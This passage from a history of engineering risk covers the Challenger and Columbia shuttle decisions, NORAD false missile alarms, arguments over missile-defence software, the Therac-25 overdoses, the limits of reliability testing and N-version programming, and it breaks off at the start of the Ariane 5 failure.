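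The programme's worst accident happened on the ground on 27 January 1967, when fire broke out in the Apollo 1 capsule during a countdown rehearsal and killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. Pure oxygen filled the cabin, which contained many flammable materials near possible sources of ignition. The review board found that nobody had identified the severe fire hazard. Neither kind of analysis would have helped much, since engineers can't rate or calculate the risk from a hazard they haven't identified.

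After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA reduced flammable materials and gave crews better means of escape. According to Jones, the fire also changed attitudes, as working engineers could now challenge a design at any time and everyone was afraid of another death. But such fear is hard to pass on to people who were not there, and Apollo's later successes seemed to confirm that careful design made risk estimates unnecessary. NASA took that belief into the shuttle programme.

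### The O-ring seals, 1977 to 1985

The shuttle first flew in April 1981. Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift it. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments in Utah, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments, and putty in front of the rings shielded them from heat. The secondary ring was a backup for the primary one. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch either ring.

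The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the problem with the booster joint back to a test in 1977. Thiokol filled a booster case with water at high pressure, and the sides of the joint bent apart instead of closing together. The company didn't expect this to cause serious problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, one warning of catastrophic failure, and the Commission found no reply to either.

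In 1980 NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R, although it noted in the entry that the secondary ring might not seal once the pressure passed 40% of its maximum. Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1 in December 1982 because of further tests. The following March, less than a week before the next launch, NASA waived its requirement for a backup. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would nearly always work.

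Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981, eroding it to a depth of 0.053 inches. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and showed in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA kept flying with this margin of 0.005 inches.

A safety test probably caused some of the damage. Technicians checked the seals by pumping air between the rings, and in early 1984 NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, from 50 or 100 on most earlier flights. Engineers came to think that the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas through at ignition. The Commission's records show heat damage in the field joints, which connect the main segments, on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen.

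In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its booster joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and soot got past the primary rings in two field joints. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the recovered parts, found grease as black as coal between the rings. After a flight that April, engineers found that gas had eroded a secondary ring in another kind of joint, at the nozzle. This led in July to a launch constraint, a formal bar to further flights. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it six times in a row.

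### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before *Challenger*'s scheduled launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the Kennedy Space Center would fall to about 22°F overnight. Cold makes rubber stiff, and Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He feared that the primary ring would take too long to seal, and that the joint might meanwhile open too far for the secondary ring to work.

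That evening Thiokol's staff discussed the problem by phone with officials at Marshall and Kennedy. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, presented its recommendation not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that they might then have to wait until April. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring at 75°F. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

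Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching, using a sketch and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend a launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, and Vice reports that his superior signed it instead. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, decided not to tell the officials who would make the final decision about the dispute.

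*Challenger* took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. Hot gas burned through a field joint in the right booster, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch. All seven people aboard died, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe.

Boisjoly and Lund both told the Rogers Commission that the burden of proof had been reversed that night. In a normal review, Marshall's officials made the contractor show that its boosters were ready. This time, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the change until days later. The reversal decided the outcome because neither side knew enough about cold rubber to prove its case. Under the usual rule, that lack of proof would have stopped the launch.

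### What the temperature records could have shown

The people on the call could have learned more from the data they already had. Seven earlier flights, launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, had come back with heat damage in the field joints. Those flights alone suggest no clear trend. The Rogers Commission published a plot of them beside one that also included the undamaged flights, which had all launched at 66°F or above. The table counts the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered.

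| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 1 in 253. The stronger leak test could also explain the damage, because all four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure. But six of the fifteen flights after that change had damage, and the chance that those six would include the four coldest was still only 1 in 91.

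In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used logistic regression to estimate the chance of O-ring damage at each temperature, based on flights with and without damage. They then modeled the later steps toward an accident, from erosion of the primary O-ring to failure of the secondary one. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The University of Waterloo has used the paper to teach students the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data.

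The 13% estimate is uncertain because the statisticians had to extrapolate to a temperature 22 degrees below that of any earlier flight. They also knew about the accident, so they knew that temperature was worth studying. Even if the figure is right, the joints had an 87% chance of holding. No analysis could have proved to Marshall that the launch would fail, but a 13% chance of killing seven people was still a very good reason to wait for a warmer day.

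### Feynman and the two estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked how likely NASA had thought such a loss was. His appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, gives estimates ranging from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

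Engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the shuttle's main engines, those at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Management again claimed 1 in 100,000.

NASA had better evidence for its boosters. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Jones describes an earlier study that was needed because a shuttle was to carry a plutonium-powered probe. In that study, NASA set aside a historical failure rate of 1 in 40 and chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

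The shuttle's own record could not settle the matter, because 24 safe flights are compatible with very different risks:

| Chance of losing a shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.025% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 22% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 93% |

The 24 flights without a loss ruled out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 12% per flight. Ruling out risks above the managers' figure with the same confidence would have taken nearly 300,000 flights without a loss. A single loss is much more informative than those 24 successes. Someone who thought in 1985 that the managers were 100 times as likely to be right as the engineers should have thought, after the 25th flight was lost, that the engineers were about 8 times as likely to be right as the managers.

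NASA could have learned from near misses without waiting for a loss. In a count of safe flights, a flight with a burnt seal is a complete success, but Feynman saw the erosion as a warning that the joint wasn't working as its designers intended. He compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis showing that the shuttle's near misses before 1986 could have revealed a much higher risk than NASA assumed.

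Managers had treated the erosion as evidence of safety. On one flight the gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius, and since tests showed that a ring would fail only after losing a full radius, they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. Some of the measurements used to fit the formula for predicting erosion were also twice the predicted value, so the next burn could easily be twice as deep as expected.

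Feynman found the same decline in standards for the engines, where turbine blades were cracking. The original rule certified an engine for half the time that two samples had run without failure. After inspectors found cracks at 1,375 seconds, measured at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the safety factor of two. It justified this by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, though two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, some argued that a crack counted as a failure only if the blade broke, and that by this definition no engine had failed. He noticed no such decline in the testing of the shuttle's software.

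### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The launch decision has had two competing explanations ever since. The more familiar one is that managers knew the launch was dangerous and took the risk because they were behind schedule. The Commission's findings encouraged this view. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the Commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous.

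The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar theory but gave it up. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the managers had followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed the flight was an acceptable risk. She called the underlying process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed it. Writers on AI companies have since borrowed the term. At NASA, engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it, and judged that it was within safe limits. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement, and they came to expect the damage. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had come to expect rather than with the original design, which had allowed for none.

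Vaughan described two conditions that kept this going. NASA had a "culture of production", in which meeting schedules and budgets was part of doing the job properly. It also had "structural secrecy", in which the way it divided work and information hid how serious the problem was, even if nobody meant to conceal it. Unlike the Commission, she saw a waiver as the outcome of a formal risk assessment, and granting one as a normal way to comply with the rules. Jones quotes her conclusion that "It was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster."

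If a few managers gambled, NASA could solve the problem by replacing them. But if Vaughan is right, new managers in the same system would eventually make the same kind of mistake.

One criticism is that she makes the night of 27 January sound too ordinary. Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) puts more weight on the pressure to launch and on the account of Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch recommendation. Thiokol's engineers had not come to see a launch at 31°F as normal. They opposed it unanimously, and their managers overruled them only after NASA, an important customer, objected to their advice.

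Vaughan already accounts for production pressure, but as part of routine decisions rather than a motive for breaking rules. The testimony partly supports her. Boisjoly told the Commission that bench tests had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", by which he meant conditions like those of earlier flights. He had therefore accepted some erosion, and objected to the cold because it went beyond what the shuttle had already survived. NASA's process also required numerical evidence to stop a launch, so Marshall's managers may have seen their demand for data as ordinary rigour. Vaughan's account explains the years of flying with damaged seals very well, but it is less convincing about the evening before the launch, when Reinartz knew that the contractor had first advised against launching. He discussed its concerns with Marshall's director but chose not to tell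 the shuttle programme's senior managers outside Marshall.

Jones instead objects that the shuttle's design was too dangerous. The crew sat beside the rockets, not above them, behind fragile heat-shield tiles and with no means of escape during launch. He draws partly on normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will sometimes fail however well people run them. The design explains why a failed seal killed everyone aboard, but it explains less well why NASA kept launching with a seal that it knew was burning. The shuttle's second loss also began with damage that engineers had seen many times.

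### *Columbia* and what NASA had not learned

After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster joints and created a safety office that reported directly to its administrator. A review of every failure mode raised the number of critical items from 2,369 to 4,686. The agency also returned to probabilistic assessment, partly because nobody could decide which items to fix first. Early studies found that a small number of them accounted for most of the risk.

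One of these studies nearly predicted the next accident. In 1988 NASA invited Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineering professor at Stanford, to study part of the shuttle. She recalls in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) that she chose the heat-shield tiles because some astronauts were worried about them. Her study found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure, and that insulating foam falling from the external fuel tank could knock tiles off. Marshall managed the tank and Kennedy looked after the tiles, so neither centre was responsible for the whole problem.

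By 1996 NASA seemed to have changed. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors, found an open culture that encouraged people to raise safety concerns. On 16 January 2003, during launch, a piece of foam struck the leading edge of *Columbia*'s left wing, rather than the tiles underneath that Paté-Cornell had studied. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit. Managers refused because they considered foam strikes a maintenance problem and because turning the shuttle might disrupt its schedule and experiments. According to Hoke (2011), they said they would request images only if there was a "mandatory need", which the engineers could not show without the images. On 1 February the damaged wing failed during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

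The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the *Challenger* disaster. Managers had come to accept falling foam because earlier shuttles had returned safely despite it, just as their predecessors had accepted O-ring erosion. This is good evidence for Vaughan's theory, since different people repeated the pattern 17 years later. But she contributed to the board's report, so it does not independently confirm her theory.

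The board also found that the safety office, which was meant to be independent, was funded by the programmes it was checking. The shuttle's programme manager was responsible for safety, schedule and cost, which made some compromise on safety inevitable. The board recommended a separate technical authority that would be responsible for the engineering requirements and decide whether to waive them. Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint.

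NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to carry out its own technical investigations, and later gave formal technical authority to engineers outside the programmes. When the shuttle flew again in 2005, crews inspected the heat shield in orbit. Jones notes, however, that Congress's auditors found in 2018 that NASA's commercial crew programme, which buys astronaut flights from private companies, had not implemented this separation of technical authority.

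### How dangerous the early shuttle was

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses. Estimates of its risk had changed greatly by then:

| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before *Challenger* | about 1 in 100 |
| Study for a plutonium-powered probe, after *Challenger* | 1 in 78, for the ascent only |
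| First attempt to cover a whole flight, 1995 | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 |
| NASA's rough estimate after *Columbia*, 2005 | about 1 in 100 |
| NASA looking back, flights 1 to 9 | 1 in 9 |
| NASA looking back, flights 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 |
| Actual record, 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

The retrospective figures come from a NASA study, as described in a news report quoted on collectSPACE. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) explains the method. Analysts took the agency's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, and applied it to the shuttle as it was at earlier dates. If the figures are right, even the engineers who alarmed Feynman had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

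At those rates NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights, and had only a 7% chance of completing the first 24 safely. It completed all 24, so either it was lucky or the figures are somewhat too high. The analysts who built the model knew how both shuttles had been lost, which may have led them to rate those dangers highly. The flight record can't settle the question, because two losses in 135 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19, a range that includes the engineers' figure. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million.

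An average also doesn't show how the risk changed. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights and one in the next 110. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, although engineers often expect a new machine to become steadily safer as they gain experience. The risk fell in steps, mostly after the two disasters, and sometimes rose when NASA gave up safety margins for better performance. Over the whole programme, it fell almost tenfold.

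## Software too complex to test fully, 1960 to 1996

Engineers could measure the burnt seals on boosters recovered from shuttle flights, but a faulty program usually leaves no such trace. It may run correctly for years until it receives an input that makes it fail. From about 1960, governments relied on programs that could have such faults to detect the start of a nuclear war.

### False alarms of a nuclear attack

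NORAD, the joint command of the United States and Canada, watched for Soviet missiles. On 5 October 1960 its radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, according to Wright (2015) in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. The radar was picking up echoes from the rising Moon. These echoes take about two and a half seconds to return, compared with a few hundredths of a second for echoes from a missile, but the designers had not allowed for objects so far away. Officers soon realised that the alarm was false. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack implausible.

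In the 1970s NORAD linked its warning systems through computers at its Colorado headquarters. On 9 November 1979 the screens there and at other command centres showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war took off without him. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

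Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, described being woken at three in the morning by a call reporting 250 missiles, and then by another reporting 2,200. He knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A minute before he meant to ring the president, a third call told him that the other warning systems showed nothing. (The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* places the calls in June 1980 instead.)

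A 46-cent computer chip caused the alarms of 1980. NORAD regularly sent the other commands a message giving the number of missiles launched, normally 000. On 3 June the chip changed some zeros to twos, so the message reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Commanders called off further action because the satellites and radars had detected no launches. The fault recurred three days later, while NORAD was running its computers to find the cause. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that some crews started their engines again.

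In 1979 and 1980 people stopped the response to false alarms by comparing the computer's message with sensors that did not depend on the faulty part. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that these "human safeguards" left no chance of any irretrievable action. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He argued that satellites might have seemed to confirm the alarm if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, and that officers might have been more willing to believe it in a crisis. A few harmless alarms in calmer times are therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis.

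Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had also asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. It got one after the alarms.

### How unreliable software became an engineering problem

Programmers had discussed such failures long before. In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee sponsored a conference called "Software Engineering" at Garmisch in West Germany, and Naur and Randell (1969) edited its proceedings, *Software Engineering*. Hardly anyone used the term then, and Randell (1996) recalled in *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports* that the organisers meant it to be provocative. It implied that programmers, unlike bridge builders, had no way of knowing that a design would work before they built it. A programming book from Manning quotes one participant, J. W. Graham, comparing programmers to the Wright brothers, who would "build the whole thing, push it off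 the cliff, let it crash", and start again.

*Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) sets out the standard story, in which people who had never met were shocked to find that they had the same troubles and agreed that there was a "software crisis". Hellige (2006) argues that the conference organisers greatly exaggerated the crisis while offering recipes for solving it. They were founding a discipline, so they had something to gain, as Lederberg had when he warned about contamination in space. But large programs, including IBM's main operating system of the period, were arriving late and full of errors. Treating unreliability as an engineering problem suggested that better methods would fix it, but critics of missile defence argued that no method could make some systems reliable.

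### Missile defence in 1969

In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of radars and computers that would guide nuclear-armed interceptors towards incoming missiles. Slayton's *Arguments that count* (2013) compares how physicists and computer scientists judged the risks of missile defence from 1949 onwards. Physicists led the opposition to Safeguard. They could calculate how an attacker might fool the radars with cheap decoys or blind them with a nuclear explosion.

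Some computer scientists also objected, warning that nobody could test Safeguard's software against a real attack. Among them was J. C. R. Licklider, who had directed the Pentagon's early funding of computer research. These critics had practical experience of large projects going wrong, but they lacked equations like the physicists', and their argument carried less weight. The physicist Richard Garwin, quoted in a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Slayton's book, thought such systems would fail for physical reasons anyway, "so why should I waste my time on software?" His choice was sensible, but it left open whether the software would work if the physical problems were solved.

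The Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard in August 1969. The Army declared the system's only site, in North Dakota, fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. Safeguard never faced an attack, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked.

### Parnas's case against "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, would use weapons in space and on the ground to destroy missiles at every stage of their flight. The organisation running it appointed a panel to advise on computing. One member, David Parnas, had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic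 Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

Parnas began by explaining why engineers can trust most machines after limited testing. Mechanical systems usually behave continuously, so a small change in input produces a small change in output. A beam that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also hold 15, but a program may handle 10 and 20 correctly and fail at 15, because changing a single digit can make it run different instructions. Engineers can test a simple digital device in all its states, and a computer chip consists largely of repeated small circuits that they can test one at a time. Software has far too many states to test them all, and little repetition. If a program's behaviour depends on 100 yes-or-no conditions, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

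People can rely on ordinary software because its users find the faults and programmers repair them. Parnas wrote that the Navy took programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Companies release a program once they find new errors slowly enough, without knowing that it is correct.

A missile defence would have no such period of repair. Its first real use would be in a nuclear war that might last about an hour. It would have to work with part of its own network destroyed, against missiles and decoys whose behaviour the attacker could change that day. The program would also have to meet strict deadlines without anyone knowing its workload in advance.

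Parnas considered several remedies and rejected them all. Mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered fewer than 500 lines, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to write the specification. (Researchers have since proved much larger programs correct, which weakens his objection about size but not the one about specification.) Better engineering methods reduce errors, but they work best for people who have built similar systems before, and nobody had built one like this. He trusted rule-based AI, an approach pioneered in DENDRAL, even less than ordinary software, because its makers added a rule whenever they met a new case and could not predict when the program would fail.

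John McCarthy, who had objected to Weizenbaum's moralising nine years earlier, now objected to Parnas. He wrote that no accepted principle of computer science showed that such a program was impossible to write and debug, and he suspected the critics of political motives. Parnas answered that he had claimed only that nobody could know with confidence that the program was right, not that it was impossible. Both messages appeared in *RISKS-1.2* (1985), an early issue of the RISKS Forum, an online digest about computer failures. McCarthy's point about accepted principles was fair in 1985, since much of the evidence on large software projects came from experience rather than theory. But it did not answer Parnas's narrower claim, because programmers may be able to write a program that nobody can check.

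Martin Moore raised a better objection. He had written most of the central software for destroying errant rockets at Cape Canaveral. Nobody could fully test that system either without blowing up a rocket, yet he judged its risk acceptable. Moore showed that people sometimes have good reason to trust software before its first real use. But his system's task was much easier, because its makers knew the rockets' designs and no enemy was trying to defeat the system.

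### The advisers' reply

The remaining panel members, known as the Eastport Study Group, accepted more of this criticism than their conclusion suggests. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with them that August, reported in the RISKS Forum that they agreed nobody could produce the software for the existing official design with the techniques of the time. One estimate based on that design put the software at 24.61 million lines of code.

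The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) criticised planners for designing the weapons first and leaving programmers to write the software to control them. It recommended a looser design whose parts depended less on central coordination. Each part would need simpler software, and the loss of one would do less damage to the rest. Engineers could also test small parts and infer how the whole would perform. On this basis, the group concluded that the necessary software was within reach of technology that could be developed in the next several years.

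The benefit of a decentralised design depends on its parts failing separately. Suppose 100 battle stations each have a 90% chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance that fewer than 80 work is only about 1 in 1,200. But suppose they all run the same program, and there is a 10% chance that the attack triggers a fault in it that disables every station. Each station still has a 90% chance of working, but there is a 10% chance that none of them does. Peacetime tests on a few stations might reveal worn-out parts and ordinary bugs, but they could not reproduce tactics that the enemy had kept secret.

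The group also asked less of the system than Reagan had. It expected early versions to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, not to be nearly perfect, whereas Reagan had offered the public something much closer to complete protection. The group's goal made the software problem easier, because a defence that only has to create doubt can do so despite many faults. Horning heard one argument that the system did not have to work at all as long as it was a credible deterrent.

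Horning would not have taken responsibility for producing the software, although he could not rule out some useful version. He told the panel that each tenfold increase in a program's size brings new kinds of problem, so success with a million lines would not guarantee success with ten million. He expected reliability to be sacrificed first, because its absence is hard to see before deployment. Parnas had noted that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued. The United States never built the full system, so neither side's prediction was properly tested.

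### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, faulty software caused the Therac-25, a radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), to give massive overdoses to six hospital patients, at least three of whom died. There were 11 of the machines, in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from public documents. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, adds that nobody ever investigated them officially, so information about how AECL wrote the software is incomplete.

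The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam roughly 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right parts into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient directly. AECL's earlier machines had hardware interlocks, physical devices that blocked the beam unless the parts were in place. On the Therac-25, AECL removed many of these and relied on software, some of it reused from the earlier machines.

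In March 1986 an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if an operator finished correcting the screen within that time, one part of the program missed the change. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The fault appeared only once operators had become quick at the keyboard, so a slow and careful tester would not have found it.

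A second fault contributed to the last accident. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero, and the counter returned to zero every 256th time the program added to it. If the operator pressed a key at that moment, the program skipped the check.

AECL kept denying that its machine could be responsible. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the failure but suspected a switch. They modified the turntable's position sensing and claimed that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. The following winter the company told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused a patient's injury. After the first Tyler accident, its engineers suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. When a second patient in Tyler received an overdose in April, the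 hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will by typing quickly.

AECL left programming errors out of its original safety analysis, although the machine depended on software for most of its safety. It nevertheless estimated the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. *The Therac-25 Incidents* describes a wider habit among engineers of assuming that software will not fail and therefore looking only at the hardware when something goes wrong.

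The best evidence for the value of interlocks comes from the older Therac-20, which had the same editing fault. At a teaching hospital in Chicago, a physicist found that students' unusual typing sometimes blew the machine's fuses because the hardware stopped the beam. Nobody was hurt there. AECL eventually added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25.

Leveson and Turner blamed the accidents mainly on poor engineering practice and overconfidence, and warned against attributing them to one or two bugs. They also found the case unusual, because most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as leaving out a situation the program must handle. A program can meet its requirements perfectly and still cause such an accident.

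### Why testing cannot show a very low failure rate

The 4-in-a-billion figure raises the question of what evidence could support such a number. Aviation authorities say that a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli asked whether testing could show that a program meets a standard like this.

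If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, engineers need a test long enough that a program with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. That means e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T is about 3/λ. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed | On one computer | On 10,000 computers at once |
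|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | about 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million hours | about 340 years | about 12 days |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | about 340,000 years | about 34 years |

If the program fails even once, the engineers need a longer test, and if they repair it, they must start again because it is now a new program. The test inputs must also resemble those the program will receive in use, or even a long test is of little use.

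Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which use the falling rate of failures during debugging to predict the rate that will remain. These models still require impractically long testing, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a program fails once in 1,000 hours and each repair halves the rate. Twenty repairs would bring the rate to about one failure in a billion hours. But each failure takes twice as long to appear as the one before, so finding all 20 would take about a billion hours, or 120,000 years.

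The result is most limiting for the strictest standards. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability levels people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Such levels can still be useful. For example, about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that an emergency shutdown program will fail no more than once in 1,000 uses. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can meaningfully quantify software reliability in at least one kind of case, and that following a standard without quantifying reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that quantification will not be practical everywhere.

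### Whether independently written programs fail independently

Engineers had hoped to get around the limits of testing with N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails in one hour out of 100,000, and they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only about 3 times in 10 billion. Testing each program to that individual failure rate would take only about 300,000 hours, which 100 computers could finish in four months.

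This calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. If just 1 failure in 100 affects two programs at once, the majority will be wrong about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. To rule out that rate by experiment, engineers would need to watch for joint failures over billions of hours, which is the kind of testing that using several programs was meant to avoid.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption at failure rates high enough to measure. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to solve a simple missile-defence problem, deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers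 accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had checked more thoroughly.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Chance could not plausibly explain a tenfold difference on so many tests. Some of the students had made similar mistakes, and some different mistakes caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

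Voting would still have helped. An average program failed about 700 tests in a million. The published counts imply that in an average group of three, at least two programs would have failed the same test about 37 times in a million, a 19-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 1. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 30.

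Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment covered a single problem and its programmers were students, so it cannot give the rate of shared failures for professional software, but it does show that separate authorship is not enough to justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest in the method has revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to write. The lower cost removes one old objection, but anyone using these versions still has to find out how often they fail together.

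### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time. It behaved normally for 36 seconds, until the two inertial reference systems, which measured its position and movement, failed at almost the same time. The rocket then swerved, broke up and exploded. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) places the loss about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. Nobody was aboard, but the explosion destroyed four scientific satellites.

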